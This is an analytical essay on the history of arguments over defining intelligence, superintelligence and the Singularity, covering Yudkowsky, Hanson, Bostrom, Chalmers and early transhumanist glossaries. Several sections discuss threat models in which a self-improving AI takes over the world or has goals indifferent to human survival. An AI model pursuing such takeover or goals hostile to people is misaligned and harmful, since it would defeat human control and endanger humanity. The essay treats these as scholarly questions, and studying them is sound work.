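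"Efficient" means that the resources an agent uses also matter. When Hanson asked how optimization differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals, Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimization power. He also didn't want to rate natural selection as intelligent as human engineers. Evolution has produced astonishing designs, but it has had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10<sup>44</sup> experiments. He therefore suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used.

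Muehlhauser and Salamon adopted this definition in 2012. They started from Legg and Hutter's sentence, which they called the "optimization power" concept of intelligence, and added efficiency. They thought that if two agents could achieve the same things, the one that needed far less computing power was acting more intelligently. They also wanted to avoid common objections to human-centred notions of intelligence, such as the claim that an AI could never be intelligent because it would lack consciousness or emotions. They replied that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and that chess programs already pursue goals without consciousness.

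Their definition answers that critic, because an argument about machines that achieve goals does not depend on whether they feel anything. But it combines two views that their sources had kept separate. Legg and Hutter had explicitly excluded efficiency from intelligence, and dividing by resources can rank a weaker machine above a stronger one. If one machine achieves 60 bits with ten computers and another achieves 20 bits with two, the first gets 6 bits per computer and the second gets 10. The second is more intelligent by this definition, but a person worried about losing control of a machine should worry more about the first.

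### Outcomes, preferences and resources

A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* pointed out that real outcomes do not come in separate units, so anyone calculating optimization power must first choose how to measure them. Suppose a machine that can cut cubes with sides of up to 10 cm is meant to cut one with sides of no more than 5 cm. If all side lengths count equally, half of the possible cubes are good enough, and cutting one of them counts as 1 bit. If all volumes count equally, only one-eighth are good enough, since halving the sides divides the volume by eight, and the same cube counts as 3 bits. This resembles the problem with Legg and Hutter's reference machine, because in both cases a choice unrelated to the agent changes its score.

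Preferences are hard to identify because nobody can see them directly. Thirty coin flips produce one of about a billion possible sequences, and someone can always invent a mind afterward that wanted exactly that sequence and so showed 30 bits of optimization power. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed that people have a reason to believe in a mind if stating what it wants and how powerful it is makes the whole description of events shorter. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because it is simpler to say that it always lands heads than that it wants to land heads.

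His rule excludes most invented minds, but it depends on how long a description is, which again depends on the language. Another problem, raised by one commenter, is that a positive score can be evidence against a mind. An outcome in the best 1/1024 scores 10 bits, which looks like evidence that something was trying to achieve it. But if we knew that any mind in the area would have managed at least 100 bits, a score of only 10 would be evidence that no mind was involved.

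A commenter called Toby tested the measure with two tasks, each of which requires an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all ones or all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a music file that sounds good. Many more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits. But a few lines of code can solve the first task, while writing good music takes far more of what people call intelligence.

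Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because we see the short program at once. It would be harder for a mind that tried random outputs and learned only whether each was right or wrong. He was right, and his answer shows that the bits measure how improbable the result would be by chance. But in giving it he also conceded Toby's main point, since optimization power does not measure how hard the task is for any agent that can see a pattern. Yudkowsky thought people should build the ordinary notion of an impressive achievement out of optimization power and some facts about human minds, but he did not give a formula for doing so.

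Hanson criticized Yudkowsky's treatment of resources, writing that "simply 'dividing by the resources used' makes little sense". He proposed that Yudkowsky use a production function, the economist's tool for describing how a system's output depends on each of its inputs. One could then ask how much more a system achieves with a little more memory or time.

Yudkowsky's own example shows that dividing bits by operations can be badly misleading. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, so both get 40 bits per trillion operations. But the second mind is far better at searching. A 40-bit outcome turns up by chance about once in a trillion tries, so if one random guess took one operation, pure guessing would do about as well as the first mind. Two trillion guesses would reach only about 41 bits, far short of the second mind's 80.

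In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", but he doubted that production functions would solve the problem. Economists can add up different inputs and outputs because markets give them prices, but working out those prices also takes intelligence. Information is also hard to count as an output, since a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering. If one mind gets better results than another with the same resources, it is more intelligent, and in other cases there may be no answer. Wang later came to a similar conclusion about comparing versions of his own system.

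Hanson was right about the division, and Yudkowsky was right that economics has no ready-made alternative. But with only a partial ordering, no one can say that a machine has become 1% smarter, or twice as smart, and Yudkowsky's account of an intelligence explosion depends on how large each improvement is compared with the last. In 2012 LessWrong users were still asking, in *How to measure optimisation power*, whether there was an agreed measure. One user replied that Yudkowsky's measure had little practical use and preferred the test that Legg had developed from the universal measure.

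### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence had left "smarter" unexplained. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he distinguished three ways in which a system could be superintelligent.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a computer copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, the way humans are smarter than chimpanzees or dolphins.

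His 1998 usage excluded groups such as the scientific community. By 2014 he had added a collective form, under which a group could qualify if it performed well enough. No present-day company or community did, because the definition requires performance far beyond anything that now exists.

He expected the forms to have different strengths. A fast mind would be best at long series of steps that must happen in order, and a large group would be best at work that can be split into separate parts. A mind of higher quality might solve problems that neither of the others could. But any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so he thought they could achieve the same things in the long run.

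The earlier definitions treat these forms differently. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. A copy of a human brain that gives the same answers 10,000 times as fast therefore gets the same score as the original. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the result depends on which resource we count. The fast copy does the same number of calculations for each answer, so it is 10,000 times as efficient per second but no more efficient per calculation. Adding members to a group increases both what it can achieve and the resources it uses, so by this definition a collective superintelligence could be less "intelligent" than one of its members. The quality form comes closest to what Legg, Hutter and Yudkowsky were trying to measure.

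Wang did not think superintelligence deserved serious analysis. He represented it as a system whose skill and rate of learning both keep rising, and complained that its supporters said nothing definite about it except that it would be superhuman and incomprehensible. That complaint is unfair to the speed form, which requires only a human mind running on a faster computer. We could follow its thoughts if someone slowed them down. The complaint is fairer to the quality form, which Bostrom explained mainly by comparing humans with other animals.

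## When was the quarrel about words, and when was it about the world?

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that disappears once the parties agree on what a word means. In 1998 Bostrom called one question about the Singularity purely verbal, and other arguments may be verbal too, because "intelligence" has many meanings. As Cohnitz explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020), people who find that their dispute is merely verbal should declare it over. If they are mistaken and the dispute is not verbal, they stop arguing about something real.

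### Two tests

Yudkowsky borrowed his test from Taboo, a party game in which a player gets a partner to guess a word without saying it or five related words. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), he described baseball as a group contest in which people hit a thrown ball with a long wooden cylinder and then run between four safe positions. He recommended that whenever a word causes trouble in an argument, each person say what they expect to see, or how they think something works, without using the word, its synonyms or a newly invented label.

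His example is the question of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says yes, meaning that the air vibrates. Barry says no, meaning that nobody hears anything. Once they stop using the word "sound", they have nothing left to argue about. But if Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to live, they will still disagree no matter which words they avoid.

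The test can also expose false agreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of any group of futurists would agree that AI would arrive within thirty years. But he suspected that their predictions would turn out to be quite different if they had to describe them without words like "computers" or "think".

The philosopher David Chalmers developed a more careful version, the "method of elimination", in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He starts with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. The answer is yes if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but no if it means passing in front of it, then to one side, then behind it.

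Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises entirely from a disagreement about what a word means. To test for this, the parties stop using the word and see whether they still disagree about any part of the original dispute. People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer will probably still disagree about whether he stabbed his ex-wife, but people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may agree on everything else about Pluto. Many disputes combine a verbal disagreement with a real one.

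Chalmers suggests handling questions of the form "What is X?" by replacing X with numbered versions. If one person defines freedom as doing what you want and another as being the ultimate source of your choices, they can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and see whether they still disagree about either. Chalmers counts any remaining disagreement as real, including a moral one, whereas Yudkowsky mainly checks whether the two people predict different things.

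### Where the tests fail

The replacement words may be as unclear as the original. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader called PK asked for a definition of "Friendly AI" (Yudkowsky's name for AI that is reliably good for humanity) that didn't use the word "friendly". Michael Vassar defined it as an optimization process that moves the universe towards "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration". PK then banned "shared", "strong", "attractors" and most of the other words in that phrase. Another reader replaced the phrase with goals that some percentage of humans would hold in "reflective equilibrium", and then had to define that term too.

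Yudkowsky said that PK was using the technique correctly, but he did not offer his own definition. He thought readers would misunderstand it without a lot of groundwork, and wrote that Taboo "won't let you cross a gap of months in an hour". That is a reasonable limit on the method, but without a definition PK could not tell whether Yudkowsky had a clear idea that was hard to explain or an unclear one.

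People may also ban the wrong word. Another commenter pointed out that Albert and Barry could both be right about Socrates, because Albert might mean the poisonous herb hemlock and Barry the conifer of the same name, whose needles make a harmless tea. The test gives them no way to know that "hemlock" is the word to ban. The commenter suggested that they design an experiment together, since they would notice the problem when they wrote down how to prepare the drink. This method is less useful for disputes about machines that nobody has built than for disputes about poisons.

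Sometimes people run out of other words for stating a disagreement. Suppose two people agree on every other fact about an action but disagree about whether it is right. They can replace "right" with "what one ought to do", but that hardly helps, and once they have banned every moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement. Chalmers denies that the disagreement is therefore verbal. He calls the concepts behind such disagreements "bedrock" and suggests that "ought" and "conscious" express them. He thinks they are rare, and that nobody could plausibly claim that "car" expresses one.

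A verbal dispute can be worth having. Whether an act counts as torture may affect how a court treats it, and astronomers had practical and cultural reasons to care what "planet" should mean. Chalmers therefore treats his method as a rough guide, and those who use it must still judge whether the remaining disagreement is real.

### Can intelligence explode?

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky defended a scenario he nicknamed "foom", in which an AI improves itself until it can take over the world. Haggstrom (2013) summarises the timescale as perhaps weeks or even hours. Early on, Hanson stated their main disagreement in terms that hardly depend on the meaning of "intelligence". He asked how likely it was that a single hand-coded system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

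They also agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly.

Hanson also described the feedback loop without mentioning minds. In a post that he and Yudkowsky collected, he imagines a company called UberTool whose tools are each useful for improving the others. It asks investors for millions of dollars and plans to keep its improvements secret, using them to make still better tools until it can take over the world. Hanson expected investors to be sceptical. Tools had always helped people make better tools, but he counted at most three times in history when this had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

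His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its own inventions to become better at inventing, but the team never got far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop was too weak, because a mouse helps with a small part of an inventor's work and doesn't change the brain that does the rest.

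This disagreement is about how much of the work of improving tools the tools themselves do. If better tools speed up only a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast tools cut the total time by a tenth. If the tools do all the work, that limit disappears. Hanson's comparison is therefore good evidence that most feedback loops are weak, but it doesn't settle what would happen with a machine that could do every part of AI research.

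The word "explosion" did cause some confusion, which Chalmers's method of numbering a word's senses can clear up. Let explosion₁ be a jump in growth after which the world economy doubles every few weeks, and explosion₂ be one project overtaking the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson thought explosion₁ was quite possible, since another jump like those in his history of the world economy would produce it. He rejected explosion₂, which Yudkowsky thought likely. Someone who heard only that Hanson doubted the "intelligence explosion" could easily conclude that he expected the future to be much like the present.

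Late in the debate, Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required about sixty doublings of a system's ability in roughly a week, or one every 2.8 hours. He objected that you can always get runaway growth on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and ignoring everything that slows them down. His estimate depends on a scale of ability that neither man had defined, so it is more useful as a challenge to name the abilities that would grow and say what would keep them growing.

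In June 2011 Hanson made fun of the word "intelligence", which he thought described an average of how well something does many mental tasks. He compared it to "better", which describes many unrelated improvements. He imagined someone who discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and, above all, better at improving the theory. After several rounds this person can make almost anything better and could end up owning or conquering the world, so everyone should hope the person is nice. Hanson thought this was silly because having a single word for many improvements doesn't imply that a single discovery would produce them all.

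*The Futility of Intelligence*, a LessWrong post, uses a cruder test. It takes claims about AI and either replaces the word "intelligence" with "magic" or deletes it, so that a machine simply takes over the world "by inventing nanotechnology". This is a good way to show that somebody has not explained how the machine would do it. But deleting the word is different from replacing it with a description. "The machine will find designs that human engineers would need decades to find" leaves out the word and still makes a claim that may be true or false.

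Hanson's joke has the same limit. It shows that Yudkowsky needed a reason to think that many mental abilities have a common source, but he gave some of his reasons when he debated Hanson in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital that month. He cited the *g* factor in people's test scores, humans' dominance over chimpanzees despite being close relatives, and the success of science as a general method in many fields. No comparable evidence suggests that better hair and better investments have a common cause.

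Hanson answered with other explanations. In a list of his reasons that Muehlhauser reproduces, he argues that human and primate brains differ only modestly, and that humans pulled ahead mainly by sharing culture. Once a species can pass on what it learns, knowledge accumulates, so a small difference in brains could have produced a large difference in power. He also thought each mental task uses many separate parts of the brain, which would make people's scores on different tasks rise and fall together without any single faculty behind them.

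The two men were now arguing about evidence. One issue was whether gains would be local, meaning that one project could keep them to itself. Hanson expected AI developers to share or trade their improvements, while Yudkowsky thought that parts of one AI would often be useless in another with a different design. Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded that Hanson still held his view. He argued that Google's better software gave it a large advantage over its competitors, but that the gain was small relative to the world economy, and he expected insights about intelligence to be similarly limited.

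The other issue was the return on improving a mind, or how much further improvement each gain makes possible. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky listed both issues among the questions that still needed research. He wanted to examine evidence such as the chess champion Garry Kasparov's match against "the World", a large group of players who chose their moves together. Kasparov won, which suggests that many weaker minds cannot always match a stronger one, though a single chess match is weak evidence about companies or laboratories.

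The dispute over an intelligence explosion was mostly about the world. The words made it hard to see how much Hanson accepted, and "intelligence" made it too easy to assume that every ability would rise together. But when both men described the scenario in other terms, they still disagreed about its probability by at least a factor of ten.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers wanted critics of the explosion to say exactly which step they rejected. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he defined three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

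1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. The qualification does not make the argument trivial, because a machine that is simply unable to design a better one is a counterexample, not a defeater.

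For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on whether their method can be extended to produce greater intelligence. Programming is easy to extend, since a programmer can usually improve a program. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it smarter either, though Chalmers thought copied brains would help researchers find a method they could extend.

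The third premise is the explosion itself. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as a human, because 1.1<sup>49</sup> is about 107.

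But suppose the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Chalmers thought this kind of diminishing return was perhaps the most serious objection of its type. Multiplying the gains together gives

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

so even after infinitely many generations the machines would be only about 21% more intelligent than their human designers. Both cases begin with the same 10% step, which is why evidence that people can build one slightly smarter machine would not settle the matter.

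Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on other people's mathematics and because we can only call the difference "small" if we already have a scale for it.

The choice of scale can even determine whether returns diminish. Suppose we give humans a score of 100, and each generation of machines scores 10% more than the last. Now replace every score with its logarithm to base 10. Humans score 2, and each generation adds about 0.041, a gain of 2% at first but only 1% by the time the score has reached 4. The machines are the same, but their percentage gains are now shrinking. A machine that scored 100 times as high as a human on the old scale scores only twice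 as high on the new one.

Chalmers saw this problem and required a scale that fits our intuitions about intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting. That leaves a lot of room for a verbal dispute, because two people could agree about everything each machine can do and still disagree about whether returns were diminishing. They could avoid the dispute by asking how long each generation takes to design the next, or which particular problems it can solve.

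A journal symposium produced 26 responses, and Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came close when he objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements can approach a limit, as in the 21% example. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. He was right about the logic, but defining a generation that way doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to build it. McDermott's point works better as a reason to doubt the proportionality thesis.

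Another exchange was largely verbal. Selmer Bringsjord argued that AI++ is impossible because no ordinary computer can create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can. He was treating a rise in intelligence as a move to a higher class of computation. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same class, so a machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein and still belong to it. Bringsjord's theorem and Chalmers's prediction are compatible when stated without the word "intelligence". The two still disagreed about whether human minds go beyond ordinary computation, but Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on that.

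At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher offered a parody much like Hanson's. If people could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thought this deserved a serious answer. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain eventually sets a limit. The same doubts apply to machines, except that a machine's designer can also change its "brain". The parody challenges the proportionality thesis rather than claiming that a word is vague, and Chalmers thought objecting to that thesis was perhaps the critics' most promising option.

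### Is there one scale on which machines can pass us?

Chalmers's three levels make sense only if we can compare the intelligence of any two systems. Many people deny that we can, because they hold that intelligence is a collection of different abilities, and that even if one number sums these up fairly well for humans, it might not for a machine that is brilliant at algebra and hopeless at conversation. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in an article published by IEET, that Chalmers consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers did define them in the published version, but only in terms of an unspecified measure of intelligence.

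"Smarter than human" makes sense without a scale if a machine does better than every person at every mental task, because nobody then needs to decide how much each task counts. The phrase is harder to apply when a machine is better at some tasks and worse at others, which is also when people would want to know whether an intelligence explosion was about to start.

Chalmers therefore rebuilt the argument without "intelligence". It needs one ability, G, that amplifies itself, and another ability, H, that we care about. G might be skill at programming, and H skill at science, persuasion or warfare. The argument then has two premises:

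- People can create a system with more G than they have, and any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the G of the best system that its owner can create.
- A large enough increase in G will produce any given level of H.

Suppose people score 100 for programming and can build a system that scores 110. That system is 1.1 times as good as they are, so it can build one that scores at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. The next can build one that scores at least 133.1. If H rises far enough with G, H explodes too. The argument doesn't require programming to be intelligence, or H and G to be parts of the same thing.

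This answers the objection that the explosion makes no sense because intelligence is not a single quantity. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise requires anyone claiming a singularity to name a quantity and to say that its growth will accelerate and that this will cause a break in human history. Programming skill could be that quantity if someone says how to measure it. The proportionality thesis remains, now as a claim about programming, and its percentages still depend on the scale used.

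The second premise makes explicit much of what people had assumed when they used the word "intelligence". People feared AI because they thought a machine that became extremely good at programming would also become good at inventing weapons, making money or manipulating people. Chalmers called this a substantive open question. He found an explosion more plausible in scientific ability than in happiness, and thought "intelligence" might correlate more reliably with skill at calculation than with wisdom.

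He also weakened the premise. G doesn't have to improve the machine's own H if it improves the machine's ability to build other systems that have H. A programmer who knows nothing about chess can write a program that beats a grandmaster. This makes the link easier to accept for abilities a machine can practise inside a computer, but it is still harder to accept for abilities that depend on experience of particular people or places.

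In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends the ordinary word "intelligence" by comparing it with "strength". When we say Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother, we mean he would win at weightlifting, boxing, wrestling and so on, and we don't need to believe in a single essence of strength to say it. This is a good defence of the word as a summary, but it depends on the abilities occurring together. If a machine could lift a car but not open a jar, we would have to describe what it could do instead of asking whether it was strong.

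The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different worry, that any measure people invent will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least track something humans care about. This is enough for his purpose, because a machine that far surpassed us at things we care about would matter even if the measure was too centred on humans.

The complaint about a single scale was therefore largely about words when people used it to argue that an explosion was impossible, since G and H can replace the disputed word. But it was also a warning about which abilities would rise together, which is a question about the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky had much the same disagreement over whether one insight could improve a mind at everything.

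### Would a more intelligent machine be kinder?

In 2008, Yudkowsky described his views of roughly a decade earlier. He had assumed that if anything was truly right, a superintelligence would work out what it was and do it, so he saw no need to give the machine good goals in advance. He later came to regard this as a dangerous mistake.

The assumption is easy to make because people often use "intelligent" as praise. We might say that somebody who devotes a brilliant mind to counting blades of grass is not really intelligent. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence included "general wisdom", and many people would not call someone who wanted terrible things wise.

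Let intelligence₁ mean skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal, whatever it is. Let intelligence₂ mean intelligence₁ together with good goals. A machine with a very high level of intelligence₂ is benevolent by definition, but engineers might build a machine that has only intelligence₁. Someone might insist that such a machine would not be "truly" intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous.

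In 2012 Bostrom named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He was using "intelligence" in roughly the first sense, so a machine could be superb at planning and have making paperclips as its only goal. He wrote "more or less" because there are exceptions. For example, a very simple machine could not hold a very complicated goal, and a machine whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

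Defining intelligence as skill at achieving goals makes the thesis easier to believe, but the thesis doesn't follow from the definition alone. Someone could accept intelligence₁ as the meaning of the word and still think that any mind good enough at prediction and planning would discover moral truths and start to care about them.

Chalmers traced this disagreement to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that a perfectly rational being could want anything. Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral, in which case an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He also noted that Kant's view is reassuring only if intelligence comes with rationality, and if the definition of rationality does not already include morality. If it does, the dispute over the word "intelligence" becomes a dispute over the word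 "rationality".

People could also misread the orthogonality thesis as a prediction that AI will have bad goals, but the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Which goals are likely depends on how people build the machine. Chalmers expected a copy of a human brain to begin with roughly human values. He was more worried about systems bred by artificial evolution, since anything selected for reproducing itself has little reason to put another species first. A critic who thinks engineers will reliably give machines good goals can accept the orthogonality thesis and still be an optimist.

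Hanson was optimistic even if AIs did not share human goals. He argued in 2009 that it mattered more for AIs to obey the law than to want what we want, much as people live peacefully among strangers whose values they don't share. Chalmers replied that a machine far more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey human laws. This dispute is about power and incentives, and both sides can state it without the word "intelligence".

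"Benevolent" is ambiguous too. It can mean good for the people alive now, or morally good from a neutral point of view. Chalmers noted that if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, replacing humans with machines would arguably be good in the neutral sense, though bad for us. On this view of value, a moral superintelligence might not keep people alive, even though somebody who hears that it would be moral might reasonably infer that it would.

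The method of elimination helps only up to a point here. If two people disagree about whether replacing humanity would be right, they may have reached one of Chalmers's bedrock concepts, with no simpler words for stating their disagreement. But people who want to survive can ask, without using any moral words, whether a machine that is extremely good at prediction and planning would leave humans alive. The verbal part of the argument was the claim that such a machine must be kind because kindness is part of being intelligent. Without it, the optimists still had to defend the claims that great skill at reasoning changes what a mind wants and that it would come to want humans to survive.

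## What did people try before the 2012 wiki proposal?

Yudkowsky's and Chalmers's methods can settle a dispute for the people having it, but newcomers may bring a different idea of what "Singularity" means. Participants also tried more lasting remedies, some long before either man published his method. A few proposed alternatives to the word "Singularity". Others wrote glossaries, FAQs and wiki pages, though often for reasons other than ending arguments.

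### Better words than "Singularity"

Before Hanson's 1998 debate, Damien Broderick had already used a different name for the Singularity in his 1997 book *The Spike*. He chose the word because he thought a graph of technological progress against time would look like a spike. The name vividly conveys rapid change, but it doesn't refer to smarter minds, and a spike on a graph usually comes down again. The SF Encyclopedia discusses the book in its entry on the Singularity.

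In the same debate, Peter McCluskey proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension". He thought Vinge's idea was useful because it led people to expect change to follow an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, instead of a straight line. But he worried that the mathematical term "singularity" led people with apocalyptic tendencies to imagine a sudden jump from one level to another.

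Vinge liked "the transcendence" because it did not suggest that anything would become infinite. He thought its greatest weakness might be its association with religious transformation, which is a problem for a term meant to counter apocalyptic thinking. Sandberg was already using "Transcension" for one version of the Singularity, so the new word would have had two meanings from the start. The 2013 reprint of Hanson's debate does not include McCluskey's comment.

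Alexander Chislenko's "Concept Horizon" depended on the observer. He wrote that such a horizon has many possible points of entry and keeps moving, and that most people had already reached the point where they could no longer predict civilisation's development. Vinge's claim was quite different because it required superhuman minds.

In September 2004, Brad Templeton (2004) asked readers of his blog for suggestions in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. Templeton, who had published a hypertext edition of one of Vinge's novels, thought the concept needed a name but complained that "singularity" was "wrong for those who understand the mathematical meaning and meaningless to those who don't". He gave the origin of language as an example. Creatures without language could never have understood poetry, however long someone explained it, yet nobody could name the moment when a language capable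 of Shakespeare arose. He wanted a word that suggested both a blind corner and acceleration, and admitted that a blind corner does not suggest acceleration.

Templeton made a small mistake of his own. He wrote that 1/x grows exponentially as x approaches zero, when its growth is hyperbolic.

Brian Atkins, who helped found the Singularity Institute, replied that Templeton was imagining a slow change. After a hard takeoff, he said, people could look back and say that everything had changed during, for example, 75.8 hours in 2018. He also thought Vinge had meant a specific moment, the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence. Templeton wanted a name for a continuous process and Atkins wanted one for an event, so they would have disagreed about any word that clearly meant one or the other.

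Another reader, Brian Hurt, suggested "technological phase change". He did not think progress could become infinite, because the speed of light and other physical limits restrict how fast information can travel and how much of it anyone can store. When ice melts, it follows rules that nobody could work out from the behaviour of ice, and some of it can melt while the rest stays frozen. This was probably the best suggestion, because it allowed for both a gradual change and a failure of the old rules. But scientists can predict very accurately when ice will melt and how water will behave, so the comparison doesn't suggest an unknowable future.

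Others offered "tipping point", which epidemiologists use for the moment when an outbreak suddenly spreads, and "the point of anthesis", when a flower opens. Broderick pretended to struggle for an idea before proposing "the Spike". Yudkowsky suggested "International Talk Like a Pirate Day", then remembered it was already taken.

In January 2006 a reader called Steve told Templeton to hurry, because the existing term was well established. Steve was an Esperantist and knew how hard it is to change the way people speak, but he suggested "The Emergence" anyway. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* had come out since Templeton's post, and the first Singularity Summit followed a few months after Steve's comment.

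By then "Singularity" was in the titles of well-known essays and a bestseller, and in the name of the institute that many of these people supported. Using another word would have made it harder for newcomers to find any of this. Most of the replacements also described only one feature. "The Spike" suited people who cared about speed, and "Concept Horizon" suited people who cared about prediction, but anyone who thought another feature was essential had a reason to refuse the new word. The vagueness of "Singularity" caused quarrels, but it also let all of these people use the word, which probably helped it survive.

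### Glossaries on the Extropians list

In July 1997 Rick Knight told the Extropians list that he was compiling a glossary of terms related to the Singularity. It was research for a story that he hoped somebody might turn into an optimistic film like *Contact*, because he disliked films that used technology to scare people. He did not mention any confusion about the word "Singularity".

Sandberg answered the next day that he had already collected "neologism and terms" on his website. He listed more than twenty that he thought were relevant, including "AI", "nanotechnology" and "now shock", but he did not define the Singularity.

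Sandberg ran the online lexicon himself. Each letter had its own page, and many entries named the person who had coined the term and the year. The D page of Transhuman Page's *Word Page*, dated March 2000, has 18 entries. One is "death forward", Chislenko's term for changing yourself so quickly and deeply that you stop being the same individual. Another is the doomsday argument, which uses our place in the sequence of all humans to estimate how long humanity will last. Sandberg explained the argument, warned that it was "hotly debated" and linked to an introduction by Bostrom.

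He treated "Singularity" similarly on a separate page of links, where he wrote that the word had no clear definition and gave two senses. Transhuman Page also quoted a joke definition from *Godling's Glossary*, which called the Singularity "the Techno-Rapture" and a black hole in the Extropian worldview.

Bostrom was meanwhile drafting a FAQ about transhumanism, and that August he posted its entry on superintelligence to the Extropians list (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*). The entry repeated the definition from his paper of that year almost unchanged, with "greatly outperforms" replacing "much smarter than". The definition prevented some arguments about machinery and consciousness because it left both open, but it gave no way to measure "outperforms" across so many fields. The published FAQ credits dozens of people for ideas, questions and sentences, including Bryan Moss and Harvey Newstrom, who had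 each at some point asked the list about the meaning of "Singularity".

### Why not borrow Sandberg's glossary?

The Extropy Institute's list of definitions was older than any of these. More (2001) posted it to the Extropians mailing list on 23 December 2001 and asked for help updating it. It had first appeared almost ten years earlier, and he had not properly revised it since 1994. He wanted to link to it from the institute's new FAQ and use it as a reference elsewhere on the site. Most of the words had first appeared in *Extropy* magazine. He had removed some that never caught on, and he knew many others were missing. Other people could suggest entries, but as the compiler he decided what went in.

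More's list gave only one sense of "Singularity": a point or short period when humanity's self-guided evolution would accelerate so much that nobody could reliably conceive of what came afterwards. AI appeared only as one of several technologies behind the acceleration, alongside nanotechnology and neuroscience. The entry credited Vinge and gave the year 1986, although he had used the word in *Omni* in 1983. It also left out the smarter-than-human minds that he had called the essence of the Singularity.

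The list defined slang such as "smart-faced", which meant being under the influence of brain-enhancing drugs at a party, but it had no entry for "intelligence", "artificial intelligence" or "superintelligence". Several definitions used the word "intelligence" without explaining what More meant by it. For example, the list defined "extropy" as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, life and several other things.

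Yudkowsky replied less than an hour and a half later with nine entries, some of them from glossaries in his own papers. He described a "hard takeoff" as a Singularity that takes hours or weeks instead of months or decades. He did not define "Singularity", so a reader would have had to use More's definition, under which a hard takeoff would have meant a very fast period of very fast change. The entry mentioned an AI that rewrites its own source code, but only as the most likely cause. His entry for "seed AI" explained this kind of self-improvement better. A seed AI is designed for recursive self-improvement and needs only enough ability to begin improving its own code, so it does not have to start out superintelligent.

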